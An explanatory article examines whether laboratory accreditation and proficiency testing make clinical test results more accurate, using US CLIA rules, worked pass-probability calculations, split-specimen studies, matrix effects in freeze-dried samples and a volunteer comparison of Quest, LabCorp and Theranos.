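# Do laboratory accreditation and proficiency testing make test results more accurate?

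## What do accreditation and proficiency testing check, and what would count as better results?

Medical laboratories measure substances in blood, urine and tissue, and doctors use the results to diagnose and treat people. Two kinds of outside check are meant to keep those results accurate. In accreditation, an outside body inspects a laboratory against a written standard and formally recognises it as competent to do specified tests. In proficiency testing (PT), an organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and scores the results they send back. Much of the world calls PT external quality assessment (EQA). American PT grew out of a 1946 survey of volunteer laboratories, and some US laboratories have had to take part in PT since the 1960s.

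A laboratory can pass its inspections, score well on its proficiency testing samples and still report wrong results for patients. Following a single test shows how this can happen.

### One glucose test, from arm to report

Suppose a doctor orders a blood glucose test for a patient with diabetes. A nurse draws the blood, labels the tube and sends it to the hospital laboratory. Staff there log the tube, spin it to separate off the cells, and load it onto an analyser, which measures the glucose concentration in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Someone checks the result and releases it to the doctor, who uses it to decide whether to change the patient's insulin dose.

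A blood glucose test can go wrong at almost any step. A nurse can put one patient's label on another patient's tube. Blood cells keep consuming glucose in the tube, so a long delay before analysis lowers the reading. The analyser may have drifted since its last calibration, and a clerk copying the result may type 190 instead of 109.

US federal rules, in eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* (the eCFR is the government's online code of regulations), cover nearly all of these steps. PT covers fewer. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, a report for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, mapped the path of a PT sample against the path of a patient's. Side by side, for the glucose test:

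| Step | What an inspector can check | What a PT sample goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A request on file with the patient's identity and the test wanted | Nothing |
| Drawing, labelling, transport | Written procedures for each, and whether staff follow them | Nothing: the sample comes from the PT organisation, usually in a different container |
| Receipt | A record of the date and time; criteria for rejecting a bad tube | Receipt and logging, often with a flag so that the computer creates no patient record |
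| Preparation | Processing instructions; reagents within their expiry dates | Preparation, which for freeze-dried material includes dissolving it |
| Measurement | Proof of accuracy and precision from before first use; calibration checks at least every six months; two control materials on each day of testing | The whole measurement |
| Release | Control results within limits before any patient result goes out | The laboratory's usual check of the result |
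| Report | Copies of reports for at least two years | A report to the PT organisation instead of the doctor |
| Treatment | Nothing | Nothing |

Inspection is broad but indirect. Inspectors come every two years and work largely from procedures and records. They can find out whether the laboratory ran its controls, but they do not repeat a patient's glucose test. PT is much narrower but more direct within its range, because someone outside the laboratory compares its result with a target value. Peterson and colleagues pointed out that PT typically misses steps before and after the analysis, even those wholly within the laboratory's control, so a PT score will not reveal a swapped label.

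For most listed tests, a US laboratory receives five proficiency testing samples at least three times a year. Its usual staff know which samples these are, but must run them alongside patients' samples, by the usual method and the usual number of times. They may not send the samples to another laboratory for testing, or discuss the results with one before the deadline.

### Who requires the checks

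In the United States, the legal basis is the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. According to CMS's *CLIA Certification*, a facility that runs even one test on human samples for health care generally needs a certificate. Purely forensic laboratories are among the exceptions, and New York and Washington State run their own approved programmes.

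The certificate's requirements depend on the test. "Waived" tests are simple and have a low risk of a wrong result. A site that runs only these tests must follow the manufacturer's instructions, but it has no routine inspections or compulsory PT. Peterson and colleagues report that glucose is the most common waived test. The same patient could therefore have the same substance measured in a doctor's office without either check.

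Sites are also exempt from routine inspection if the only tests they do beyond waived ones are certain microscope examinations, done by a doctor, dentist or similar practitioner during a patient's visit. A laboratory with a wider range of tests, like the hospital laboratory in the example, must pass an inspection every two years and take part in PT for the tests on the federal list. The laboratory can choose its inspector. If a state agency or CMS inspects it, it gets a certificate of compliance. If one of seven approved private non-profit bodies does, such as the College of American Pathologists, it gets a certificate of accreditation. The private body's requirements, taken as a whole, must be at least as strict as the government's.

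In the United States, CLIA certification is compulsory and accreditation is voluntary, so a study that compares accredited laboratories with unaccredited ones doing the same kind of work is usually comparing two groups that are both inspected and both take part in PT. It can show whether private inspection adds anything to government inspection, but not whether inspection helps at all. If the two groups perform equally, both kinds of inspection might be working or neither might be.

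The effects of the two practices are also hard to separate. The College of American Pathologists requires the laboratories it accredits to take part in PT for many tests that are not on the federal list. Peterson and colleagues reported that in 2005 its programme monitored 423 substances, only 97 of which were on that list. Any advantage for its laboratories could therefore come from the inspections, the extra PT, or both. The gap has since narrowed a little. According to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024), a revision in force since July 2024 added 29 substances to the federal list and removed five.

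Elsewhere the usual standard is ISO 15189, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Medical laboratories* (2022), the final draft of the current edition, covers staff competence, equipment, calibration, the collection and transport of samples, testing, reporting and complaints. ISO writes the standard, and separate accreditation bodies send assessors to judge laboratories against it. Whether a laboratory must be accredited depends on the country. Government inspectors will have visited even an unaccredited hospital laboratory in Ohio, but one in a country without a law like CLIA may never have been inspected.

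### Bias, imprecision and the allowable error

Take one sample whose true glucose concentration is 100 mg/dL, and let two laboratories measure it five times each.

| | Results (mg/dL) | Mean | Bias | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 103, 104, 105, 106, 107 | 105 | +5 | 1.6 | 1.5% |
| Laboratory B | 91, 99, 99, 105, 106 | 100 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0% |

**Bias** is the average distance of a laboratory's results from the true value, and **imprecision** is the scatter of its repeated results. The **coefficient of variation (CV)** measures this scatter as the standard deviation divided by the mean, expressed as a percentage. Laboratory A is biased but precise. Laboratory B is right on average, but any single patient's result may be far from the true value.

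The **allowable error** is the largest acceptable deviation. For glucose, the limit in the eCFR is 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater, so results from 92 to 108 mg/dL are acceptable here. All of Laboratory A's results are acceptable, although every one is too high. Laboratory B has one unacceptable result, the 91. It would have been acceptable under the older limit of 10%, which PocketLaw, a legal reference site, still reprints. If failure rates changed after July 2024, the new limit may be the reason, rather than any change in the laboratories' accuracy.

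The example so far has assumed that the true value is known. In practice, the organizer of a PT scheme has to choose a value to treat as true, called the **assigned value** (the "target value" in US rules). It can come from a reference method, which is an especially accurate measurement procedure. It can also be the average of the participants' results, excluding outliers, calculated either for all participants or for a "peer group" of laboratories with similar instruments and methods.

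Scoring a laboratory against others that use the same method can hide a bias they all share. Suppose Laboratory A uses a brand of analyser that reads 5% high in every laboratory. For a sample with a true value of 100, its peers also report about 105, so the assigned value for the group becomes 105. Laboratory A's score then shows no bias, even though its patients' results are 5% too high. Peterson and colleagues raised this problem for LDL cholesterol and for haemoglobin A1c, a marker of long-term glucose control. Some methods for measuring these differ systematically from the reference method, and doctors use the results to judge whether treatment is working.

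Researchers also calculate a CV across many laboratories' results for the same sample. It measures how much the laboratories disagree, but it too can miss bias, because laboratories that share a bias can still agree closely.

### What "better results" could mean

There are four outcomes a study might measure, and they lie at very different distances from the patient.

Inspection deficiencies, the rule breaches that inspectors write up, are the measure furthest from the accuracy of test results. Their number depends on the inspector as well as on how well the laboratory is run. CMS therefore has a small share of accredited laboratories inspected a second time, and the regulations define a "rate of disparity" for what the private accreditor missed. In the regulations' worked example, 200 repeat inspections find 60 laboratories in breach of a major requirement. The accreditor had reported comparable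 problems in 22 of them, so it appears to have missed 38, a disparity of 19% of the 200 inspections. If accreditors miss problems at that rate, a fall in deficiencies could reflect either better laboratories or more lenient inspectors.

Proficiency testing (PT) scores come next. They are based on measurements, but only of samples that the laboratory knows are a test. They cover only the middle part of the testing process, and they compare results with an assigned value that may not be the true one.

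Then there are errors on patient samples: wrong results that go out under a real patient's name, whatever the cause, swapped labels included.

Harm to patients is the outcome that matters most. A false glucose result could lead a clinician to give a diabetes drug that the patient does not need, or to withhold one that the patient needs. But harm is a poor measure of a laboratory, because many wrong results do not change a patient's care, a careful doctor will repeat a test that looks odd, and patients come to harm for many reasons unrelated to laboratories.

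Accreditation or PT makes reported results more accurate if it reduces errors on patient samples. Most of the studies measure PT scores instead, largely for practical reasons. US laboratories have to take part in PT, and the PT organisations send the scores to CMS, so the data accumulate without extra work by researchers. Nobody routinely knows the true glucose concentration in a patient's sample, so a researcher who wants to count errors on patient samples has to arrange and pay for a second measurement.

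This substitution would be harmless if laboratories with good PT scores reliably produced accurate patient results. Peterson and colleagues called that assumption "largely untested" in 2008, twenty years after Congress had based a regulatory system on it. They thought PT probably did improve laboratories and cited considerable experience to support this, but they knew of no single study that unequivocally showed PT reduced errors on patient samples.

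### Three other explanations for a good result

Even if accredited laboratories have better results, or results improve after a PT scheme begins, accreditation or the scheme may not be the cause. Any study has to exclude three other explanations.

Accredited laboratories may get better results because better laboratories choose accreditation. American laboratories can choose who inspects them, and accreditation brings the private body's own fees and sometimes stricter requirements. A laboratory with money, experienced staff and a keen director may be more likely to sign up, and it would probably have had good results anyway. Differences between types of laboratory are large enough to mislead. A 1998 comparison that Peterson and colleagues cite found satisfactory proficiency testing performance 97% of the time in hospital and independent laboratories, against 91% at other testing sites, including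 doctors' offices. If hospitals are also more likely to seek accreditation, a simple comparison will attribute to accreditation a difference that comes from the type of laboratory.

Poor laboratories may also drop out. If 10 of 100 laboratories fail PT for glucose, and five of those give up the test rather than face sanctions, the failure rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 of 95), although no laboratory has improved. The scheme may well benefit patients by leading poor laboratories to stop testing, but this is a different effect from making laboratories more accurate. To tell the two apart, a study has to follow the same laboratories over time, including those that leave.

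Lastly, instruments improve for everyone. CMS justified its 2024 limits partly by saying that laboratory technology had become more accurate and precise since 1992. A laboratory that joined a scheme in 1995 and bought a new analyser in 2000 would show progress with or without the scheme. This effect is harder to isolate than the others, because PT may itself have helped to improve the instruments. Peterson and colleagues describe evidence from the College of American Pathologists that laboratories use PT data to compare methods, and that methods with a large bias tend to lose customers unless the manufacturer fixes them. If so, some of the general improvement is due to PT, and laboratories outside any scheme would have shared in it. Researchers could compare participants with similar laboratories that stayed out during the same years, but hardly any such laboratories exist for the tests on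 the US list, because the federal rules brought in the last laboratories doing more than waived tests on 1 January 1994.

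## How reliably does a proficiency-testing score identify a poor laboratory?

In each testing event, a laboratory tests five PT samples, and at least four of its five results for a substance must fall within the allowable error. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories*, a lower score is "unsatisfactory", and the laboratory must correct the problem and keep a record of the correction for two years.

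One isolated failure brings no sanction. Performance becomes "unsuccessful" when the laboratory fails the same substance in two events in a row, or in two of any three consecutive events. CMS then imposes sanctions under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition*, a section on successful participation. The heaviest sanctions in the eCFR include revoking the laboratory's certificate and ending its Medicare payments. The first time, however, CMS may order training or technical help instead under *Condition*, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory cannot show that it has acted on the problem, or it has a poor compliance history.

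### The chance of passing

Let p be the chance that one result is acceptable. A laboratory passes an event if all five results are acceptable, which has probability p⁵, or if exactly four are. Any of the five samples could be the one it misses, so the second probability is 5p⁴(1 − p). Altogether:

chance of passing = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* sets the allowable error for total cholesterol at 10%. For example, if a sample's assigned value is 200 mg/dL, results from 180 to 220 mg/dL are acceptable.

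Laboratory C has no bias. Its results average 200 with a standard deviation of 10 (a CV of 5%), so the limits lie two standard deviations either side of its average. If its errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, p is about 0.954, and the laboratory passes 98% of events.

Laboratory D has the same scatter but reads 5% high, so its results average 210. The upper limit is only one standard deviation above that average, so p falls to 0.84. About one result in six is unacceptable, yet Laboratory D still passes 82% of events.

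Its chance of failing any one event, f, is about 0.18. The chance of failing at least two of three events is 3f²(1 − f) + f³, which comes to about 9%. The same arithmetic for three other laboratories gives:

| Laboratory | Bias | Standard deviation, as % of assigned value | One result acceptable | Passes an event | Fails at least two of three events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 5% | 95.4% | 98% | 0.1% |
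| D | 5% | 5% | 84% | 82% | 9% |
| E | 5% | 2.5% | 97.7% | 99.5% | below 0.01% |
| F | 7.5% | 5% | 69% | 51% | 48% |
| G | 10% | 5% | 50% | 19% | 91% |

The rule works well for Laboratory G, whose average result is right at the limit, but badly for Laboratory D. D's chance of failing twice within any three consecutive events, which is what the rule counts, rises slowly, to about 21% over two years and 32% over three. Laboratory E does better than C, even though E's patients' cholesterol results are 5% too high on average, because E is precise enough to stay inside the limit nearly every time.

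A low number of sanctions is therefore weak evidence that few laboratories are poor. Olson reported in *CAP Today*, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, that only 23 of the more than 7,000 laboratories the College accredits received an order to stop a regulated test in 2014. That figure makes it unlikely that many resembled G, but it is less informative about laboratories like D, because most of them would get through a year without two failures.

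### What the calculation leaves out

These figures assume that errors follow a normal curve and that the five results are independent of each other. Neither is quite true.

Some failures have nothing to do with measurement. A technician can swap two vials or miscopy a number, and Peterson and colleagues noted that reporting on paper forms makes these mistakes more likely. A laboratory that sends its results in late normally scores zero. New York State's Wadsworth Center counts late and missing submissions towards the two-of-three rule, so a laboratory there could be "unsuccessful" without making any measurement error. Seven of the 23 orders that Olson counted were for blood gases, and he thought the handling of the PT samples was the likely reason.

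The five results are not independent if a laboratory runs all the samples in one session, on one calibration, because a calibration error shifts them all together. Suppose Laboratory C's scatter comes from a standard deviation of 4% between sessions and 3% within a session, which still combine to 5%. Its chance of failing an event rises from about 2% to about 5%, although each single result is as likely to be acceptable as before. For Laboratory D the rise is proportionally smaller, from 18% to about 21%, so a failure is now a weaker way to distinguish the two laboratories.

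The scoring can also hide errors. According to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, a guide by scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, organisers do not grade a sample unless at least 80% of results agree. Every laboratory gets full credit for an ungraded sample, so the hardest samples may not lower any laboratory's score. "Bias" in the table above also means distance from the assigned value, which, according to the same guide, usually comes from the peer group's results. If D's peers shared its 5% bias, D's p would be 0.954 and its score would look like C's.

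### One laboratory, many tests

Laboratories measure many substances, and the rule applies to each one separately. If failures are independent, a laboratory that measures 20 substances, all as well as Laboratory C measures cholesterol, has a 32% chance of failing at least one in a given testing event and a 68% chance over a year. An inspector would therefore find at least one failure in the year's records of most such laboratories.

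Two failures in three events for the same substance are far less likely to be bad luck. The laboratory with 20 substances has only about a 2% chance of this happening to any of them in a year. *Proficiency Testing 1995-2000* (Ehrmeyer and Laessig, 1995) quotes figures from the early years of compulsory PT showing that it happened to 29% of physicians' office laboratories in California. Bad luck at Laboratory C's level cannot explain so many. Some of these laboratories may have failed because they sent their forms in late, but a large share probably had real problems with at least one test.

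### Would more samples or another rule help?

Ehrmeyer and Laessig complained that PT uses too few samples for meaningful interpretation, so good laboratories sometimes fail and bad ones may pass. In an earlier paper, *Limitations of Proficiency Testing Under CLIA '67* (Laessig et al., 1992), they and three co-authors argued that PT has "severe limitations" as a regulator's main tool.

The worked case supports the complaint, though one kind of mistake is much more common than the other. Laboratory C almost never has two failures in three events, and Laboratory D usually doesn't either. Testing more samples would not by itself catch D, because D gets 84% of its results right, which is above the pass mark of 80%. With 100 samples, it would pass about 89% of the time, more often than it does now.

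Peterson and colleagues recommended evaluating alternatives both to the number and frequency of samples and to the scoring. Even the present 15 samples a year can give quite different answers:

| Rule applied to one year's 15 samples | Flags Laboratory C | Flags Laboratory D |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule: four of five to pass; flag after two failed events | 0.1% | 9% |
| Five of five to pass; flag after two failed events | 11% | 62% |
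| Ignore events; flag after three unacceptable results in the year | 3% | 44% |
| Average the 15 percentage errors; flag if the average is more than 2.6% from zero | 5% | 97% |

MLO's guide gives a pass mark of five out of five for blood grouping and compatibility tests, where a mistake can kill. For cholesterol, that pass mark would wrongly flag one good laboratory in nine. The last rule separates Laboratory C from Laboratory D best because it uses the size and direction of each error. Under the present rule, a result 9% too high counts the same as a perfect one. Averaging would also identify Laboratory E, as long as its bias stays the same all year.

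Inspectors can already review a series of PT results for patterns that suggest a systematic problem, according to Peterson and colleagues, who also recommended that organisers warn laboratories whose results are drifting towards failure. However, averaging the results does not help identify a laboratory that is erratic but not biased, because its high and low errors cancel out. Ehrmeyer and Laessig thought PT was a poor measure of imprecision in any case.

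### Do scores reflect something lasting?

If scores were mostly luck, a laboratory that did badly this year would be no more likely than any other to do badly next year.

In a small example from Ehrmeyer and Laessig, 15% of participating physicians' office laboratories in Wisconsin failed cholesterol in the first survey of 1994, 12% failed in the second, and about 3% failed both. They concluded that most laboratories with a problem had corrected it by the second survey, but a low rate of repeat failure is weak evidence of this. If failures had been random, 1.8% (15% of 12%) would have failed both even if no laboratory had corrected anything. The first result did have some predictive value, since about 20% of the laboratories that failed the first survey failed the second, compared with about 11% of those that passed the first.

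The College of American Pathologists has much more data. In *The Validity of Proficiency Testing*, Lawson, Tholen and colleagues (1995) sorted laboratories in the College's programme into three groups for each year from 1992 to 1994. The best group had no unacceptable results, the worst group was roughly the bottom fifth, and the middle group was the rest. They compared the share of laboratories that stayed in the same group for all three years with the share expected by chance. For a group that holds a fifth of laboratories each year, the share expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

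| Specialty | Laboratories | Worst group all three years: observed (expected) | Best group all three years: observed (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 5,017 | 5.1% (0.8%) | 7.0% (3.0%) |
| Bacteriology | 4,237 | 4.7% (0.9%) | 12.7% (6.7%) |
| Haematology | 1,765 | 4.8% (1.1%) | 16.8% (10.9%) |
| Immunology, numerical results | 986 | 2.8% (1.0%) | 23.1% (19.6%) |
| Immunology, categorical results | 3,480 | 1.5% (0.6%) | 32.7% (27.9%) |

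In chemistry, about 256 laboratories were in the worst group all three years, compared with about 40 expected by chance. The same pattern holds in every specialty, and Lawson and colleagues had also found it in haematology and immunology for 1988 to 1990. They concluded that scores reflect how a laboratory operates. That seems right, but the effect is moderate. If rankings never changed, about 20% of chemistry laboratories would have been in the worst group all three years, but 5.1% were. Across all three groups, only about a quarter of chemistry laboratories stayed in the same group.

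It is also unclear why laboratories stay in the same group from year to year. A laboratory that measures few substances has few chances of an unacceptable result, so it could stay in the best group without being more accurate than the others. A laboratory that is always careless with its forms could stay in the worst group. The analysis covers only laboratories with scores in all three years, so it leaves out any that gave up testing after a bad year.

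Still, these rankings pool results from a whole specialty, so they are better than the four-of-five rule at finding a laboratory that is poor throughout that specialty. With 20 substances, a laboratory has 300 results a year. About 48 of them would be unacceptable at D's level and about 14 at C's, a difference too large for chance to offset. The average rate in the College's chemistry programme in those years was lower than C's, at 0.7% to 2.2% of results. A laboratory that is bad at one test and good at 19 would be much harder to spot in the pooled figure.

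### Reading a pass, a fail and a run of scores

How much a score should change anyone's mind depends on how common poor laboratories are. Suppose that 5% of laboratories measure cholesterol like D and the other 95% like C. Before seeing any scores, an inspector would give a laboratory a 5% chance of being a D. Afterwards:

| Cholesterol record | Chance that the laboratory is like D |
|---|---|
| One pass | 4% |
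| Three passes in a row | 3% |
| Nine passes in a row (three years) | 1% |
| One fail | 34% |
| At least two fails in three events | 82% |

A single pass does almost nothing to distinguish competent laboratories from poor ones, because both usually pass. A single fail is a good reason to look for a cause, but two times out of three it is an isolated failure by a competent laboratory. Failing two out of three events is strong evidence of a real problem, though the problem may be late paperwork.

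A long run of passes is reassuring only if the laboratory has stayed the same throughout. Judging by the College's rankings, many laboratories change, so a pass from three years ago should count for less than one from last month.

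## Do proficiency-testing scores track results on patient samples?

Researchers have to remeasure patients' samples with a more accurate method to find out whether the laboratories with poor PT scores are also the ones that report wrong results for patients.

*Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995) describes how New York State's health department checked laboratories' results for two tests. On annual visits, inspectors collected part of two serum samples that the laboratory had already tested for cholesterol or for theophylline, an asthma drug that becomes toxic not far above its useful dose. They also collected the results the laboratory had reported. The department's own laboratory stored the serum below −60°C and retested it by a reference method. It obtained results for more than 200 laboratories.

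This design, called a split-specimen study, avoids several weaknesses of PT. The laboratory cannot take special care, because it finished the test before the inspector arrived. The material is ordinary patient serum. The comparison uses the result the laboratory reported, so copying mistakes count as errors along with bad measurements.

The design only suits some tests, though. It requires leftover serum, a substance that survives storage and transport, and a reference method. Cholesterol and theophylline meet these conditions. So does calcium, which is partly why Rej's department had chosen to study it next. Two samples per laboratory are also too few to separate bias from imprecision. If both results are 8% high, the cause could be consistent bias or random error.

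### Theophylline: a failure was a reliable warning

Rej reports two predictive values from Jenny and Jackson's 1993 theophylline study. Every laboratory that performed poorly on PT also performed poorly on patients' samples, a predictive value of 100%. The predictive value of good PT performance was 94%, so about 6% of the laboratories that did well on PT were substandard on patients' samples.

These are good figures, but neither is the share of poor laboratories that PT caught. That depends on how many laboratories failed PT, which Rej does not report. For every 100 laboratories, the two predictive values are compatible with any of these situations:

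| Laboratories that fail PT, all of them poor | Poor laboratories that pass PT | Share of poor laboratories that PT catches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 25% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 47% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 65% |
| 20 | 4.8 | 81% |

If few laboratories failed, PT missed most of the poor ones, in spite of the 100%.

The 100% would also be uncertain if few laboratories failed. If it is based on five laboratories, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%. With ten laboratories the lower end is 69%, and with 20 it is 83%. Rej does not divide his total of more than 200 laboratories between the two substances, so the theophylline study may have been much smaller. Failures can also be very rare. In New York's haematology scheme, only two of about 600 laboratories had an overall score below the pass mark of 80%.

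The 94% also has to be compared with the rate among all laboratories. If five in 100 laboratories failed, about 11% of all laboratories were poor, as were 6% of those that passed. A pass is therefore useful evidence, but it leaves more than half of the original doubt. The theophylline results fit the arithmetic of the scoring rules, which also suggests that a failure deserves much more attention than a pass.

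Rej also found that the bias of analytical methods in PT correlated significantly with their bias on patients' samples. This supports using PT to spot a biased method, but it is weaker support for using PT to spot a biased laboratory among others with the same method.

### Cholesterol: the averages matched

Laboratories' cholesterol results on patient samples were on average 1.47% higher than the reference method's, about the same as the average bias in the state's proficiency-testing scheme. The laboratories got 88% of patient results within 10% of the reference value, compared with about 85% in proficiency testing.

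About 12% of patient results and 15% of PT results for cholesterol were off by more than 10%, so PT gave a fair picture of cholesterol testing in New York as a whole. The similar percentages do not show that it gave a fair picture of each laboratory, because the inaccurate patient results and the inaccurate PT results could have come from different laboratories. Rej and Norton presented the cholesterol work as a conference abstract in 1989, and Rej's later summary gives no predictive values for it like those for theophylline.

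At the time of the study, doctors sorted people into risk groups using cut-offs of 200 and 240 mg/dL. Laboratories' errors put 13 specimens (4.4%) in too low a group and seven (2.4%) in too high a group. The percentages imply about 295 specimens, so roughly one in 15 was in the wrong group.

More specimens were placed too low than too high, 13 against seven, even though the average result was too high. The average bias was small compared with the scatter. Only 88% of results fell within 10%, which implies a standard deviation of about 6% if the errors followed a normal curve. With that much scatter, many individual results will be too low. The split could also easily be chance, since only 20 specimens were misplaced.

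A laboratory can stay within the allowable error on every PT sample and still put patients in the wrong risk group. If a patient's true value is 196, a reading of 204 is 4% too high and moves the patient across a cut-off, whereas a reading of 170 for a true value of 150 is 13% too high but leaves the patient in the same group.

### PT compared with a laboratory's own daily controls

Split-specimen studies are laborious. An easier method uses the control materials that laboratories measure every day to check their instruments. Comparing a laboratory's average on these controls with other laboratories' averages gives an estimate of its bias based on far more measurements than PT provides.

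Lawson and colleagues compared proficiency-testing (PT) results with daily quality-control results for laboratories that took part in both the College of American Pathologists' PT programme and a regional quality-control programme. They used rank correlations, where 1 means that PT and the daily controls ranked the laboratories in the same order and 0 means that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Substance | Laboratories | Bias | Size of bias, ignoring direction | Precision | Total error |
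|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 156 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Phosphorus | 77 | 0.55 | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| AST (a liver enzyme) | 88 (113 for precision) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Potassium | 64 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

If biases follow a normal curve, potassium's correlation of 0.42 means that about 40% of the laboratories in the highest fifth on PT will also be in the highest fifth on their own controls, compared with 20% if the two were unrelated. But about 25% will be below the middle of the ranking on their own controls, so advising all the laboratories in that top fifth to adjust their potassium results downwards would be wrong for about one in four. With glucose's correlation of 0.79, about 64% would be in the highest fifth on both, and only about 5% would be below the middle on their own controls.

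The column that ignores direction is more relevant to a regulator, who wants to know how far off a laboratory's results are rather than whether they are high or low. In that column, even the figure for glucose drops to 0.48, because much of its high figure when direction is counted comes from distinguishing laboratories that read high from those that read low.

The correlation is probably weak partly because there were few PT samples. Potassium results also differ little between laboratories (the average PT bias was about 2%, against about 3% for glucose), so chance variation in a few samples has more influence on the ranking. The potassium figure is itself uncertain, since a linear regression on 61 laboratories gave a correlation of 0.59.

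Lawson and colleagues described work by Lum and others on about 33 substances, which found that laboratories with unacceptable proficiency-testing results were more likely to have calibration problems. Laboratories use the same calibration for patient samples, so these problems could affect patients' results too.

But daily controls, like most PT samples, are manufactured, and an instrument can react differently to a manufactured sample than to fresh serum. Control and PT results could therefore agree with each other and both misrepresent how accurate the test is on patient samples.

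### When the sample itself misleads

Traditional American PT samples were made from processed material rather than unaltered patient blood. CLN (*Clinical Laboratory News*, a trade magazine) explained in 2012 that organisers needed samples that would keep and that covered a range of concentrations, so they added preservatives and more of the substances to be measured. Many samples were also freeze-dried.

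A PT sample is **commutable** if different methods agree or disagree on it as they do on patients' samples. For example, if one method reads 5% higher than another on patients' samples, it should also read 5% higher on the PT sample. Miller, Jones and colleagues warn in their review, *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment*, that samples that aren't commutable often have a bias of unknown size. The bias comes from the "matrix", which is everything in the sample other than the substance being measured.

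Rej and his colleague Norton-Wenzel tested how large the problem could be. In a single PT event, they sent New York's laboratories three samples: ordinary liquid human serum with few additions, liquid serum made from plasma, and a freeze-dried version of serum made from plasma. Where possible, they matched the concentrations. They then compared how much the laboratories disagreed on each material, using the CV between laboratories:

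| Substance | Liquid sample | Freeze-dried sample |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Sodium | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Chloride | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Cholesterol | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Calcium | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Creatinine | 10.4% | 44.9% |
| Creatine kinase | 11.2% | 33.1% |
| HDL cholesterol | 11.4% | 52.1% |

Creatinine results from New York laboratories varied widely on freeze-dried samples. The same laboratories disagreed less than a quarter as much on liquid serum, so the freeze-dried results alone would have given a misleading impression of their testing.

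The change must mostly have come from how particular methods reacted to the freeze-dried material, rather than from staff adding the wrong amount of water when they dissolved it. The wrong amount of water would have changed the concentration of everything in the vial, yet the laboratories agreed on glucose and sodium exactly as well as before. Results for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, also suggest that the methods reacted differently. They formed one bell-shaped curve on the liquid sample but two clusters on the freeze-dried sample, as would happen if the material interfered with some methods but not others.

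Keeping the sample liquid did not always solve the problem. For HDL cholesterol, the CV rose from 11.4% on ordinary serum to 28.7% on the liquid serum made from plasma, before any freeze-drying.

The increase for cholesterol from 3.9% to 5.9% also makes the split-specimen result harder to interpret. In that comparison, PT results were slightly worse than patient results, which might suggest that laboratories took no special care with PT samples. But if the PT material itself added scatter, that scatter could have masked the effect of extra care.

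### How a good laboratory fails and a bad one passes

The effect on scores depends on how the organiser sets the assigned value. In the invented cases below, both the patient's sample and the PT sample truly contain 200 mg/dL of cholesterol, and the allowable error is 10%.

| Laboratory | Patient result | PT result | Scored against the true value | Scored against laboratories with the same method |
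|---|---|---|---|---|
| H: accurate, and the PT material does not affect its method | 200 | 200 | Pass | Pass |
| J: accurate on patients, but its method reads the PT material 12% low | 200 | 176 | Fail | Pass |
| K: its method reads patients 12% high, but the PT material cancels the error | 224 | 200 | Pass | Pass |
| L: same method as J, with a calibration 12% too high | 224 | 197 | Pass | Fail |

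When laboratories are scored against the true value, J fails although its patients get correct results, and L passes although its patients don't. Scoring each laboratory against its peers corrects both errors, which is the main argument for peer groups. But K passes under either method, even though its whole peer group reports patient results that are 12% too high, and the PT results would not reveal this.

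Rej accepted peer groups only for samples with a demonstrated matrix effect. He worried that using them more widely would let laboratories keep methods that are not good enough for patients. With commutable samples, organisers could score every laboratory against a reference value, so J would pass and K and L would fail. Miller and colleagues say this is why results on commutable samples can be used to assess accuracy. Peterson and colleagues recommended supplementing routine PT with small studies using fresh frozen serum from a single patient, to find problems that the usual samples miss.

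PT samples also usually lack the drugs and breakdown products that interfere with some tests on patient samples. Rej called this a "reverse matrix effect" and cited a 1985 study by Jenny in which salicylate (the active form of aspirin) interfered with colour-based tests for acetaminophen (paracetamol). A laboratory using an affected test could score perfectly in PT but misread the acetaminophen level of a patient who had also taken aspirin.

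Organisers can also add so much of a substance that its concentration in the sample is far outside the range seen in most patients. Rej argued that a poor result on such a sample does not show how the laboratory performs in the usual range. A laboratory might, for example, dilute very concentrated samples badly but measure the rest accurately.

### The same volunteers, three laboratories

*Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) later compared laboratories using fresh blood from 60 volunteers in Phoenix, Arizona, over five days in July 2015. It compared Quest and LabCorp, two of the largest American testing companies, with Theranos, a now-defunct company that sold cheap tests on a few drops of blood from a finger prick.

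Each volunteer gave blood four times within six and a half hours. The first and last samples came from a vein, and the researchers divided each between Quest and LabCorp. In between, the volunteers went to two Theranos shops for finger-prick tests. This produced 14 samples per person, on which the companies reported 22 measurements each.

Kidd and colleagues found significant differences between the companies on 15 of the 22 measurements, after allowing for age, sex, collection time and differences between people. For total cholesterol at 200 mg/dL, results from Quest and LabCorp agreed to within 1.9%, but those from Theranos were 9.3% lower. Theranos results were also 7.1% lower for LDL cholesterol and 12.9% lower for HDL cholesterol, at levels where such differences could affect treatment.

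The two established companies sometimes disagreed. LabCorp, for instance, reported consistently lower white-cell counts. For the concentration of haemoglobin within red cells, the choice of company accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in results, while differences between the healthy volunteers accounted for only 23%.

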